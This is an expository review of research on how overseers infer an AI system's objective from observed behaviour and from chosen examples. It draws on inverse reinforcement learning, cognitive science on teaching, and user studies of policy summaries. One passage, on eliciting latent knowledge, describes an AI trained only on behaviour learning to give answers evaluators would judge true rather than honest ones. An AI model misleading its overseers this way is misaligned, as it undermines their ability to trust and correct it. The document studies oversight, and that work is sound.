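Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities of scale from those that exist only because the observer has seen too few environments. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square *x* in a maze. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or a square *y* on the way is worth a little as well. If the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only 4, and the agent goes to *y*, then *y* must be rewarding too.

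With complete control over the environment, an experimenter can find every state's reward by two rounds of elimination and a set of gambles:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, let the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds by halving the remaining range each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

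One environment can present such a choice in many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 21 environments are enough.

That much is needed even under very generous conditions. The experimenter must be able to make any action lead to any state, must see what the agent would do in every state, and must know that it plans perfectly each time. A trained network might make mistakes in an unfamiliar environment, and those mistakes would look like preferences.

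Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only move walls, on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best result from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 when each maze was chosen to narrow down the remaining reward functions as much as possible, and 0.97 when the mazes were random. So the choice of mazes mattered as well as the number, although 25 complete policies is a lot to ask of a human overseer.

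Some later results need fewer environments but assume more about the agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward if the agent randomises in a known way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that, in its setting, one agent in one environment is not enough.

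Randomness in a robot's choices helps because it shows how strong a preference is. If the robot never errs, its choices show only that its mud penalty is between 2 and 4 steps. But it might sometimes take the worse route, with the log-odds of taking the better one proportional to the difference in score. In that case, if it detours on the map with *d* = 2 as often as it crosses on the map with *d* = 4, its penalty must be exactly 3. This inference works only if the overseer knows how the robot makes mistakes.

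### A wrong aim or bad planning?

The robot crosses the mud when the detour takes 4 extra steps, although its owner wants it to go around. Its penalty for mud may be too low, or it may have the penalty of 7 that the owner intended but a planner that never considers detours of more than 2 extra steps. Both explanations fit all fifteen maps, but they call for different repairs. A better planner would fix the robot only if its mud penalty is already correct.

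The map with three muddy cells and a detour of 8 steps can separate these two robots, since only the first detours there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that in general no observed behaviour can separate the possible reward functions. They treat a planner *p* as a function that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π. An observer sees at most π, and any pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π explains it perfectly. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

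One might hope to exclude silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever π prescribes, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward.
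- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever π prescribes, and its planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

Each needs little more than a description of π. Worse, any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. The delivery robot might want to waste time and wade through mud, but plan in a way that always makes it do the opposite.

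Armstrong and Mindermann worried about machines that infer what people want and act on it. Without some assumption about how people plan, any action such a machine takes could be at least half as bad as the worst possible choice. An overseer who only needs predictions is better off, because the explanations that fit the AI's behaviour all predict the same actions. Which explanation is right matters when someone upgrades the planner or has to decide whether the AI needs a new objective.

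The argument leaves some room for optimism. People often agree about what someone wants and how badly they are going about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will suffice for machines too. Parts of their case are also not fully proved, because program length depends on the programming language and they offer only qualitative arguments that sensible explanations are more complicated than silly ones. For some AI systems the problem hardly arises, because engineers wrote the planner and know how it works, but a trained network may have no separate planner to inspect.

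### Features the overseer has no concept of

An overseer may get no sign that their understanding of the robot's goal is missing a feature. Suppose the robot actually avoids cells with a weak radio signal, and on the fifteen maps the signal is weak exactly where there is mud. An overseer who knows nothing about radio will attribute every detour to mud and predict all fifteen routes correctly. If the robot later goes around a dry cell with a weak signal, the overseer will probably think it made a mistake.

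The teaching risk defined by Haug and colleagues bounds the damage from missing features, but only someone with the full list of features can calculate it. Access to the AI's own data may not supply the missing concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator sees the same points as the drone but can't interpret them, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shapes around it than the operator does.

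Asking the AI is not guaranteed to solve this problem. The paper proves that feedback-based training that depends only on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge true, which for the robot with the radio would be "mud".

### Is there a single objective to find?

A more basic objection is that a trained network need not pursue a single goal. In the coin experiment, training used an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how good each situation was. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got there. Someone inferring the goal from the critic would have expected the actor to stop at the wall. *Probabilistic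 Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and models a network as several subagents with their own utilities.

The evidence that language models have coherent goals is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses models' choices between pairs of outcomes to argue that they have coherent value systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into a consistent part and a random one. The random share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but sometimes less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

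Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that a coherent model may also vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions intended to avoid both problems and asked each one 20 times. Leading models took an average of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question, though the paper does not claim that this proves they are coherent. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour did much worse. The paper also criticises the evidence for coherent values. When earlier researchers made a model choose which country's citizens to save, it appeared to prefer some nations over others, but when a neutral option was available, GPT-4o chose it every time.

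The answer also depends on what "actually optimizing" means. It could mean maximising the reward used in training, but Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that trained agents generally do this. In the training methods Turner considers, reward changes the network, and the resulting agent need not seek reward itself. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the online writer Gwern disagrees and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. The coin agent supports Turner's view, since it ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it reward.

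For oversight, it seems more useful to treat an objective as a compact description of behaviour, and to keep it only if it predicts behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues suggest a test of this kind. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised its moves and got stuck had a 7% probability. The calculation is impractical for large systems.

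*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* took a simpler approach. Its agents had trained on one goal at a time, so their training did not show them how to choose between two unfamiliar objects. The researchers gave each of 24 objects a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would reach more often. This single ranking per agent correctly predicted the result for 89.7% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores.

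## What do people infer from examples that someone chose for them?

People who watch someone act usually ask what goal would make the action sensible. If a neighbour leaves the house, stops at the gate and goes back in, an onlooker will guess that she forgot something, because that would explain the detour. Psychologists call this inverse planning. The onlooker has a rough idea of how a person with a given goal would act and works backwards from the action to the goal. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, cite a 2009 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum for the idea and treat it as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. In both, the onlooker weighs how well the actions serve each goal against how likely that goal seemed beforehand:

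P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Even infants seem to consider whether a person could choose. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes an experiment in which infants watched a person draw balls from a bin. They were surprised when the person was blindfolded and drew balls of a rare kind, but much less so when the person could see into the bin and might have wanted those balls.

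When a teacher picks two of the delivery robot's routes to show an overseer, the overseer has to explain both why the robot took each route and why the teacher picked those maps.

### Reasoning about the teacher's choice

Shafto and colleagues model the second kind of reasoning with a pair of formulas. Let *h* be a hypothesis, such as a possible objective, and *d* a set of examples:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

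P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The first formula describes a teacher who knows that *h* is true and favours examples that would make the learner believe it. The number α sets the strength of that preference. At zero, the teacher picks at random among true examples, and as α grows, the teacher comes to pick only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The second formula is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way.

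Each formula depends on the other, so the calculation starts with a learner who assumes the examples are random. It then works out what a teacher would show that learner and what a learner who expected such a teacher would conclude, and it repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through these steps in their heads. Brown and Niekum built the same kind of reasoning into BIO-IRL, their algorithm for learners who know that someone is teaching them.

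This example adapts a small game from the paper's appendix. Suppose a robot cleans a corridor of three cells but keeps out of one unbroken stretch of one, two or three cells. There are six possible robots, and the overseer considers them equally likely. A teacher shows the overseer that the robot keeps out of cell 1 and enters cell 3. The overseer then has to predict what it does at cell 2.

Only two robots fit, one that avoids just cell 1 and one that avoids cells 1 and 2. If the two cells came up at random, each robot would have produced this evidence one time in three, so the overseer should put the odds at 50–50. A helpful teacher would have treated the two robots differently:

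| Cells shown | Robot avoids only cell 1: learner's belief in the truth | Teacher picks this pair | Robot avoids cells 1 and 2: learner's belief in the truth | Teacher picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A teacher whose robot avoided only cell 1 had two better pairs available and would have shown cells 1 and 3 one time in five. The probability the overseer assigns to the robot also avoiding cell 2 therefore rises to (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/5), or 62.5%, even though the overseer hasn't seen what the robot does there. A second round of the calculation raises it to 69%, and further rounds bring it closer to certainty.

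### Do people reason this way?

Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In the first, 73 students played a game about a rectangle on a board. Eighteen began as teachers, who saw the rectangle and clicked on points to help someone else find it. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. Allowing for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners of the rectangle and 97% of the outside points were close to its edge, as the model predicts. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not. A learner who assumes nothing about a teacher needs six well-placed points to be certain of the rectangle.

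That comparison is imperfect because the two groups of learners saw different points. The second experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people were told about their source. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 lines and picked three to teach someone what lengths to expect. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people each saw three lines and judged whether new lines belonged to the same category. Some saw lines a teacher had chosen, and others saw lines drawn at random. Within each group, the experimenters told some people the truth about where the lines came from and told the rest the opposite.

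People who believed that a teacher had chosen the lines they saw drew the category more narrowly. Those who believed this but had actually seen random lines drew it most narrowly. Random lines tend to be close to the average length, and these people apparently took the shortest and longest lines they saw as the category's limits. An overseer could make the same mistake with a random excerpt from an AI's log by assuming that someone had picked it to show the full range of the AI's behaviour.

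In the third experiment, 86 students judged which variables caused which others. In one case, somebody switches on the first of three variables twice, and all three come on both times. The first variable may cause both of the others, or it may cause the second, which causes the third. Students who believed a teacher had made these choices favoured the first explanation, since someone teaching a chain would have switched on the middle variable to show that it causes the third. Students who believed the person was still exploring had no clear preference.

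Across the first and third experiments, learners who had practiced teaching first showed all seven effects that the model predicts, while learners who had not taught showed only four. Perhaps overseers would also learn more from chosen examples if they first tried choosing some themselves, though these experiments involved only simple shapes and causes.

People sometimes teach with clear cases well away from a boundary, even though examples just on either side of it would be better for a learner who sees them exactly. Teachers mostly did this in a 1997 study by Judith Avrahami and others, in which neighbouring examples were hard to tell apart. Shafto and colleagues reanalyse that study, and the model also predicts the teachers' choices once it allows for a learner who sees imperfectly. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot's routes on the maps with *d* = 2 and *d* = 4 are the best pair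 only for an overseer who reliably counts the steps.

### Showing and doing

The teachers in these experiments could only pick from examples that already existed. Someone who demonstrates a task in person can also change how they do it. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cook who makes a point of washing their hands in front of a beginner after touching raw chicken. They model such a person with the formula for the teacher, with the reward function as the hypothesis and a whole path as the example:

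P_showing(path | *R*) ∝ P_observing(*R* | path)^α

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. To reach one of them, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. More of the moves on the first route also fitted a different goal in the lower right corner, so the second route showed more clearly where the person was heading. Half of the participants only had to reach the goal, and the other half had to show a partner where the reward was. On the three trials that allowed this choice, those showing a partner took the clearer route 1.8 times on average, and the others about once.

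The second experiment had a more complex reward function. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, and the demonstrators knew which were which. People who were only doing the task went straight to the goal. People who were showing it to someone else detoured to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. They returned to a tile 1.4 times per round on average, compared with 0.1 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which doesn't account for teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from these indirect paths than from the efficient ones.

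The extra moves carried no penalty because they were on safe tiles, and the two groups earned about the same. The delivery robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step, so its ordinary routes contain no loops. If it looped around some mud to teach the overseer something, it would depart from the policy the overseer wants to know about. An overseer who mistook the loop for ordinary behaviour could conclude that the robot's objective rewards circling mud.

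A shared understanding normally prevents this kind of mistake. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in later work that a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration can carry special meaning because the observer knows that the actor wants to convey something. Children use this knowledge early. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) cites an experiment in which an adult switched on a lamp with their head. Children copied this method more faithfully when the adult addressed them while doing it. Otherwise, they tended to just switch on the lamp.

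### The cost of trusting a teacher

If a helpful teacher shows everything that matters, a learner has little reason to look for more. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 preschoolers and a toy made of coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and reflect the child's face. For one group, the experimenter announced that she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but she broke off afterwards to attend to something else. For a third group she made the toy squeak as if by accident, and for a fourth she showed no function. Each child then played alone.

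| What the child saw first | Different actions tried | Other functions found (of 3) | Share of playtime on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete demonstration | 4.0 | 0.72 | 68% |
| An interrupted demonstration | 5.3 | 1.30 | 53% |
| An apparent accident | 5.9 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No function | 6.2 | 1.15 | – |

The interrupted demonstration is the most informative comparison. Children in that condition saw an equally friendly adult produce the same squeak, but she might have gone on to show more, so her silence about other functions was weak evidence that there were none. After a complete demonstration, her silence suggested that there were no others. Bonawitz and colleagues consider this inference reasonable, although it was wrong because the experimenter was deliberately holding back.

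A second experiment, with 64 children, found a similar effect in bystanders. Children who overheard the demonstration given to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by those who were taught directly. Those who overheard it given to an adult found 1.31. One explanation is that the children expected a lesson for someone who knew about as much as they did to cover what they needed too, while a lesson for an adult might skip things. They may also have paid less attention when the adult being taught was their own parent. The result suggests that examples prepared for engineers could mislead a regulator who assumes they cover what a regulator needs to know.

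Zsoldos and Király tested 148 children in Hungary with a new toy, repeating three of these conditions and adding two. Children again tried fewer actions after a complete demonstration, averaging 4.4 compared with about 6 in each of the other experimental conditions. They also found fewer of the remaining functions (0.72 compared with 1.03 to 1.34), but in the comparison modelled on the original study this difference missed the corrected significance threshold (*p* = 0.044, where 0.025 was required). The difference was clear in separate comparisons with children who saw an interrupted demonstration and with children who received no intervention. Complete demonstrations therefore do seem to narrow children's exploration, but the evidence that they affect what children discover is somewhat weaker.

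In one of the new conditions, children played until they had found a function for themselves, and the adult then told them that this was how to play with the toy. They went on to explore about as widely as children who had received no instruction. If adults behave the same way, an overseer who searches for examples first may be less inclined to stop at the ones a teacher points out. But none of the learners in these studies was an adult with a duty to keep looking, and the teacher was always a person.

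### Noticing what a teacher left out

Children hold omissions against a teacher if they discover them. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach someone one function of a toy. They rated the puppet lower if they knew the toy had other functions than if it had only one, although the demonstration was accurate in both cases. When they had reason to doubt a teacher, they also explored more to make up for what the teacher might be leaving out. Hyowon Gweon told MIT News that when someone has left out something important, the learner has reason to be sceptical next time and to seek other sources.

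Younger children need another teacher for comparison. In *Order Matters*, a 2018 study by Gweon and Mika Asaba, four- and five-year-olds gave lower ratings to the teacher who left things out, but only if they had first seen one who showed everything. Six- and seven-year-olds did so whichever teacher they saw first.

The children in these studies already knew what the toy could do, as Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*. An overseer may not know an AI that well. Their paper studies children who have no way to check what they are told. In the first experiment, 225 children aged four to eleven heard one puppet explain that "a dibleur is a dibleur" and another that it was a bird. The children preferred to ask and believe the second puppet, whose claim might have been false, and switched to the first only if the second said things that were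 obviously wrong. In another experiment, children thought speakers who gave more information knew more. Saying a lot is some evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the speaker has left nothing out. If adults judge AI systems in the same way, an overseer could trust a long list of examples that doesn't cover the behaviour that matters.

### Reading examples literally or as a lesson

A teacher's choice carries extra information only if the reader interprets it as the teacher expects. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, found a mismatch between how people write instructions and how robot-control models interpret them. They asked people to watch demonstrations of physical tasks and write the instructions they would give another person. As tasks got longer, people left more for the reader to work out. The models did fairly well when such instructions referred to objects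 by their place in the scene, but much worse when the models had to infer the task itself or the separate steps.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, compares two mistakes a robot can make when it infers an objective from a person's demonstrations. The person may be literal, simply pursuing the objective, or pedagogic, choosing actions to teach a robot that assumes the person is literal. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one always does worse than a robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one.

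The three-cell corridor gives a feel for the result with a human reader. Suppose that the teacher always picks the best pair of cells for a literal reader, choosing at random if several are equally good, and that a reader left with two possible robots guesses. Averaged over the six robots, the reader identifies the right one this often:

| | Teacher picked the cells | Cells came up at random |
|---|---|---|
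| Literal reader | 83% | 67% |
| Reader who assumes a teacher | 100% | 67% |

The two mismatches are the 83% and the 67%, in the order that the theorem predicts. In this corridor, the reader who assumes a teacher is still right at least as often as the literal reader in both columns, so literal reading is not the better policy. The danger is that the reader who assumes a teacher always feels certain. With random cells, that reader is wrong one time in three and has no reason to ask for the third cell, whereas the literal reader is left with two possible robots in two cases out of three, knows it, and can ask.

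## Do examples chosen by an algorithm help people predict an AI?

Examples chosen by an algorithm can help people predict an AI, but the gains are usually modest and depend on whether the algorithm is based on good assumptions about how people learn. The evidence comes from experiments in which people watched a simulated car, robot or game player and then predicted what it would do or decided whether to rely on it. Several compare one algorithm's choices with another's but include no randomly picked examples, so they show which algorithm chooses better but not whether its choices work better than random ones.

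### When one example should be enough

Huang and colleagues built their 2017 study around a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. The car's objective weighed five features: distance from the other vehicle, acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from its goal. There were 21,216 possible traffic situations. In most of them the two vehicles never get in each other's way. The rest fall into three types, each with two possible strategies:

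- When the car has to merge in front of or behind another vehicle, it can speed up or slow down.
- When there is a vehicle ahead, it can stay behind or change lanes to pass.
- When there is a vehicle close behind, it can change lanes or speed up.

The algorithm chose a single example for an exact learner, the kind that the theory of teaching sets assumes. In the right traffic situation, every other candidate set of weights produces a path at least slightly different from the car's, so seeing the car's path once rules them all out. To learn as much from that example, a person would have to notice tiny differences between paths and know which path each set of weights would produce.

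Huang and colleagues therefore tried learner models that allow for imprecision. These measure the distance between the path the person sees and the path that a candidate set of weights would have produced. A strict version discards the candidate if the distance is above some limit. A gradual version multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(−λ × distance), where λ sets how sharply the probability falls as the distance grows. The distance can be a difference in reward, a physical distance on the road, or whether the two paths follow the same strategy. The six combinations give five distinct models, because the strict and gradual versions are equivalent when the distance is based on strategy. The researchers chose the limits and the λ values so that each model would require several examples, and did not fit the models to data about people.

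For each model, the algorithm chose up to ten situations one at a time, adding whichever most increased the modelled learner's belief in the true weights. Participants watched the examples for one model. They then saw six new situations with four possible paths in each, picked the path they thought best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence. Confidence counted in their favour if they were right and against them if they were wrong. Of the 191 participants, 161 passed an attention check.

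The best model measured physical distance and discarded candidates outright. People who saw its examples did better than people who saw the exact learner's single example (*p* = 0.025), while most of the other approximate models had little advantage. That *p*-value overstates the evidence because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a value below 0.01. The model's advantage does not seem to come from showing more examples, since the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (*r* = 0.03).

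A follow-up tested whether choosing the examples helped. Another 28 people saw the car in eight random situations. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky set, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher than those who saw the random ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). People seemed to learn less from the exact learner's example than from the random ones.

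### Showing every kind of behaviour

Participants predicted a strategy well if they had seen an example of it, but those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge in front of another vehicle tended to expect it to do so every time. Similarly, an overseer whose only example was the delivery robot's detour on the map with *d* = 2 might conclude that the robot always avoids mud, while an exact learner would conclude only that the mud penalty is at least 2 steps.

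One possible explanation is that people expect a helpful teacher to show the exceptions. Huang and colleagues suggest another, that people first predict which strategy the car will use and then which path it will take. To predict the strategy, people would need an example of each one.

Either way, the remedy is coverage, which means showing at least one example of each distinct kind of behaviour the AI can display. Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each type of situation, treating examples of only the opposite strategy as harmful. This count correlated with performance at 0.83, but they devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data. A new experiment, with 53 people in the analysis, was a fairer test. One group saw the best model's examples plus extra ones for coverage, and another saw one random situation for each strategy.

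| Examples shown | Comparison with eight random situations |
|---|---|
| Best learner model | *p* = 0.23 |
| Random, with coverage | *p* = 0.159 |
| Best learner model, with coverage | *p* = 0.049 |

With about 27 people in each group, *p* = 0.049 corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to a full standard deviation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The harm from seeing only one strategy is perhaps the more useful finding for an overseer. Avoiding that harm requires a list of the AI's possible strategies, which is easy to write for a car on a highway but much harder for an AI with unfamiliar abilities.

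### Examples that contradict expectations

The same example can be obvious to one person and surprising to another. An overseer who has only seen the delivery robot detour at *d* = 2, for instance, may be surprised to see it cross at *d* = 4.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not look for such surprises, because it gets its inequalities from routes in which the robot makes one different move. Some of these make no sense under any objective, such as a route that starts to avoid the mud and then goes through it anyway, and a person is unlikely to have them in mind. In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues replaced them with routes that a learner might really expect. Their algorithm works as follows:

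1. Sample several sets of weights that the learner could still believe in.
2. For each possible demonstration, work out the route that a learner with each of those beliefs would expect.
3. Turn the differences between the expected routes and the robot's actual route into inequalities.
4. Show the demonstration whose inequalities exclude the most remaining weights, update the model of the learner, and repeat.

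The study had 216 participants, 212 of whom were included in the analysis. They learned about three simulated agents, each with three features, by watching five to seven demonstrations of each agent. The researchers told them which features mattered but disguised the objects as abstract shapes. Participants could watch the demonstrations as often as they liked before predicting each agent's route in six new situations.

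The baseline was the team's earlier method, which uses the standard one-move alternatives. Half the participants in each condition also saw demonstrations that introduced the features gradually. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Alternatives considered | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One different move | together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
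| One different move | gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| What the learner expects | together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| What the learner expects | gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Examples chosen against the learner's expectations raised the success rate on hard tests from 37% to 44% (*p* = 0.048) but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (*p* = 0.002), averaged over both ways of introducing features. The overall difference was not significant (*p* = 0.49). The drop on easy tests came entirely from people who were shown all the features at once, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. Participants also found these examples more effortful. In theory, all four sets of demonstrations narrowed down the weights equally, so an exact learner would have done as well with any of them.

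The clearest result was that participants did worse on tests that Lee and colleagues had rated in advance as harder. The researchers rated a test as harder when fewer of the weights a learner might have in mind would lead to the right prediction. Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. A measure like this could help an organisation choose questions that show whether its overseers understand a system, since easy questions would make nearly everyone look competent.

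### Checking what the learner has understood

A fixed sequence of examples continues even if the learner has misunderstood the first one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, suspected that this had caused the poor results on easy tests, so they added tests during the lesson. After a few demonstrations about mud, for example, the learner predicts the robot's route on a new map. If the prediction is wrong, the program corrects it, shows another demonstration and tests the learner again. If the learner is still wrong, the program keeps testing and correcting until the learner gets it right.

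To choose the next demonstration, the program estimates what the learner currently believes. It uses a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many guesses, called particles. Each particle is a set of weights that the learner might attribute to the robot, along with a number for how plausible it is that the learner believes them. Every demonstration and every wrong answer gives an inequality. Particles that satisfy it keep their plausibility, while the others lose more the further they are from satisfying it. The program then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1.

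A simplified example has five particles, which represent mud penalties of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps and are equally plausible at first. If a particle violates an inequality by *x* steps, its plausibility is multiplied by e^(−*x*). The learner sees the robot detour at *d* = 2 and cross at *d* = 4, but then predicts a detour on a test map with *d* = 6.

| Mud penalty the learner may believe in | After the demonstrations | After the wrong answer |
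|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1% |
| 3 | 56% | 20% |
| 5 | 21% | 55% |
| 7 | 3% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 3% |

A model of an exact learner would fail here, because the demonstrations imply a penalty of at most 4 and the answer implies at least 6, which leaves no possible weights. In the particle filter, the most plausible belief shifts from 3 to 5, as if the learner had only partly taken in the crossing at *d* = 4. Showing that crossing again would be a sensible next step, because someone who believes the penalty is 5 would expect a detour there. When a few particles hold almost all the plausibility, the program draws a fresh set around them. If an answer conflicts with nearly every particle, the program resets the filter.

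The study compared three ways of teaching, with 68 people in each group after the researchers excluded two of the 206 participants. The first group saw only demonstrations, the second also took tests and received corrections, and the third had the complete loop, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The researchers measured regret, defined as the reward that a participant's predicted route would lose compared with the best route. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 43% lower, at 0.24, with the complete loop (*p* = 0.027). The second group averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

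Most of the gain came from the harder of the two tasks, in which an agent could fetch a skateboard to travel more efficiently. Regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33 on that task, while the averages imply that it fell from about 0.22 to 0.15 on the delivery robot task. The published statistics also imply that the teaching method accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in regret between participants, so many people who saw only demonstrations will have done better than many who had the complete loop.

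The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, so longer lessons do not explain the gain. Practice might explain some of it, because people in the complete loop had already made predictions and received corrections before the final test, which also required predictions. No group took the same number of tests chosen at random, so it is hard to tell how much the particle filter contributed.

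Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.41), so a survey would not have shown the improvement. On the skateboard task, people who received tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations rated the lesson less usable than people who took no tests did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), and some wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

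Learners might also fill the gaps themselves by asking for examples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Peizhu Qian and Vaibhav Unhelkar in which people did best with a mix of examples chosen by the AI and examples they requested. Other researchers are still working on tailoring examples to learners' beliefs. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), for instance, proposes a fully Bayesian way to choose the demonstrations.

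### Copying instead of inferring

Some people predict an AI's action by finding the most similar example and assuming the AI will do the same thing, without trying to work out its objective. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared examples chosen for these people with examples that a version of Set Cover Optimal Teaching chose for people who infer rewards.

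The experiment used two tasks. In one, an agent used six blood measurements to choose between two drugs for a simulated HIV patient, with the medical names disguised. In the other, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards. Each of the 147 participants saw one set of examples for one task and predicted nine further actions.

| Task | Examples for an imitator | Examples for someone inferring rewards | Guessing |
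|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the drug task, 78% of participants described matching the new case to similar ones, and only one person described what a treatment was for. The examples chosen for imitators were clearly better (*p* < 0.001). In the grid task, 27% described inferring the agent's goal and 15% described imitation. The choice of examples made no significant difference there. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on imitation when a subject is unfamiliar.

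On the grid, people who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and the people who understood the task best may also have been better able to explain the agent's goal. Still, imitation is clearly a weak method for an overseer, who needs to predict what an AI will do in situations unlike any of the examples.

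Both groups did much worse than the computer models of them. When given examples chosen for its own way of learning, a model answered between 67% and 100% of the same questions correctly. People also assumed that other features mattered. Some thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that only the tiles' colours guided it.

### High-stakes moments

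Some methods need no model of the learner and show the AI in situations where its choice matters most. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) scores each moment by the difference in expected future reward between the best and worst available actions, using the AI's own estimates. The algorithm keeps a few clips around the highest-scoring moments. In another version, a new clip replaces the most similar one already in the summary, and only if it scores higher, so that the clips do not all show the same sort of event.

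The experiments used three AI Pac-Man players with different amounts of training, whose average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched five clips each of two players and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better player were 2.4 times as high with high-stakes clips as with random ones. They were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, where the best player looked reckless. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with high-stakes clips as with random ones, and 5.2 times as high with the more varied selection as with random clips.

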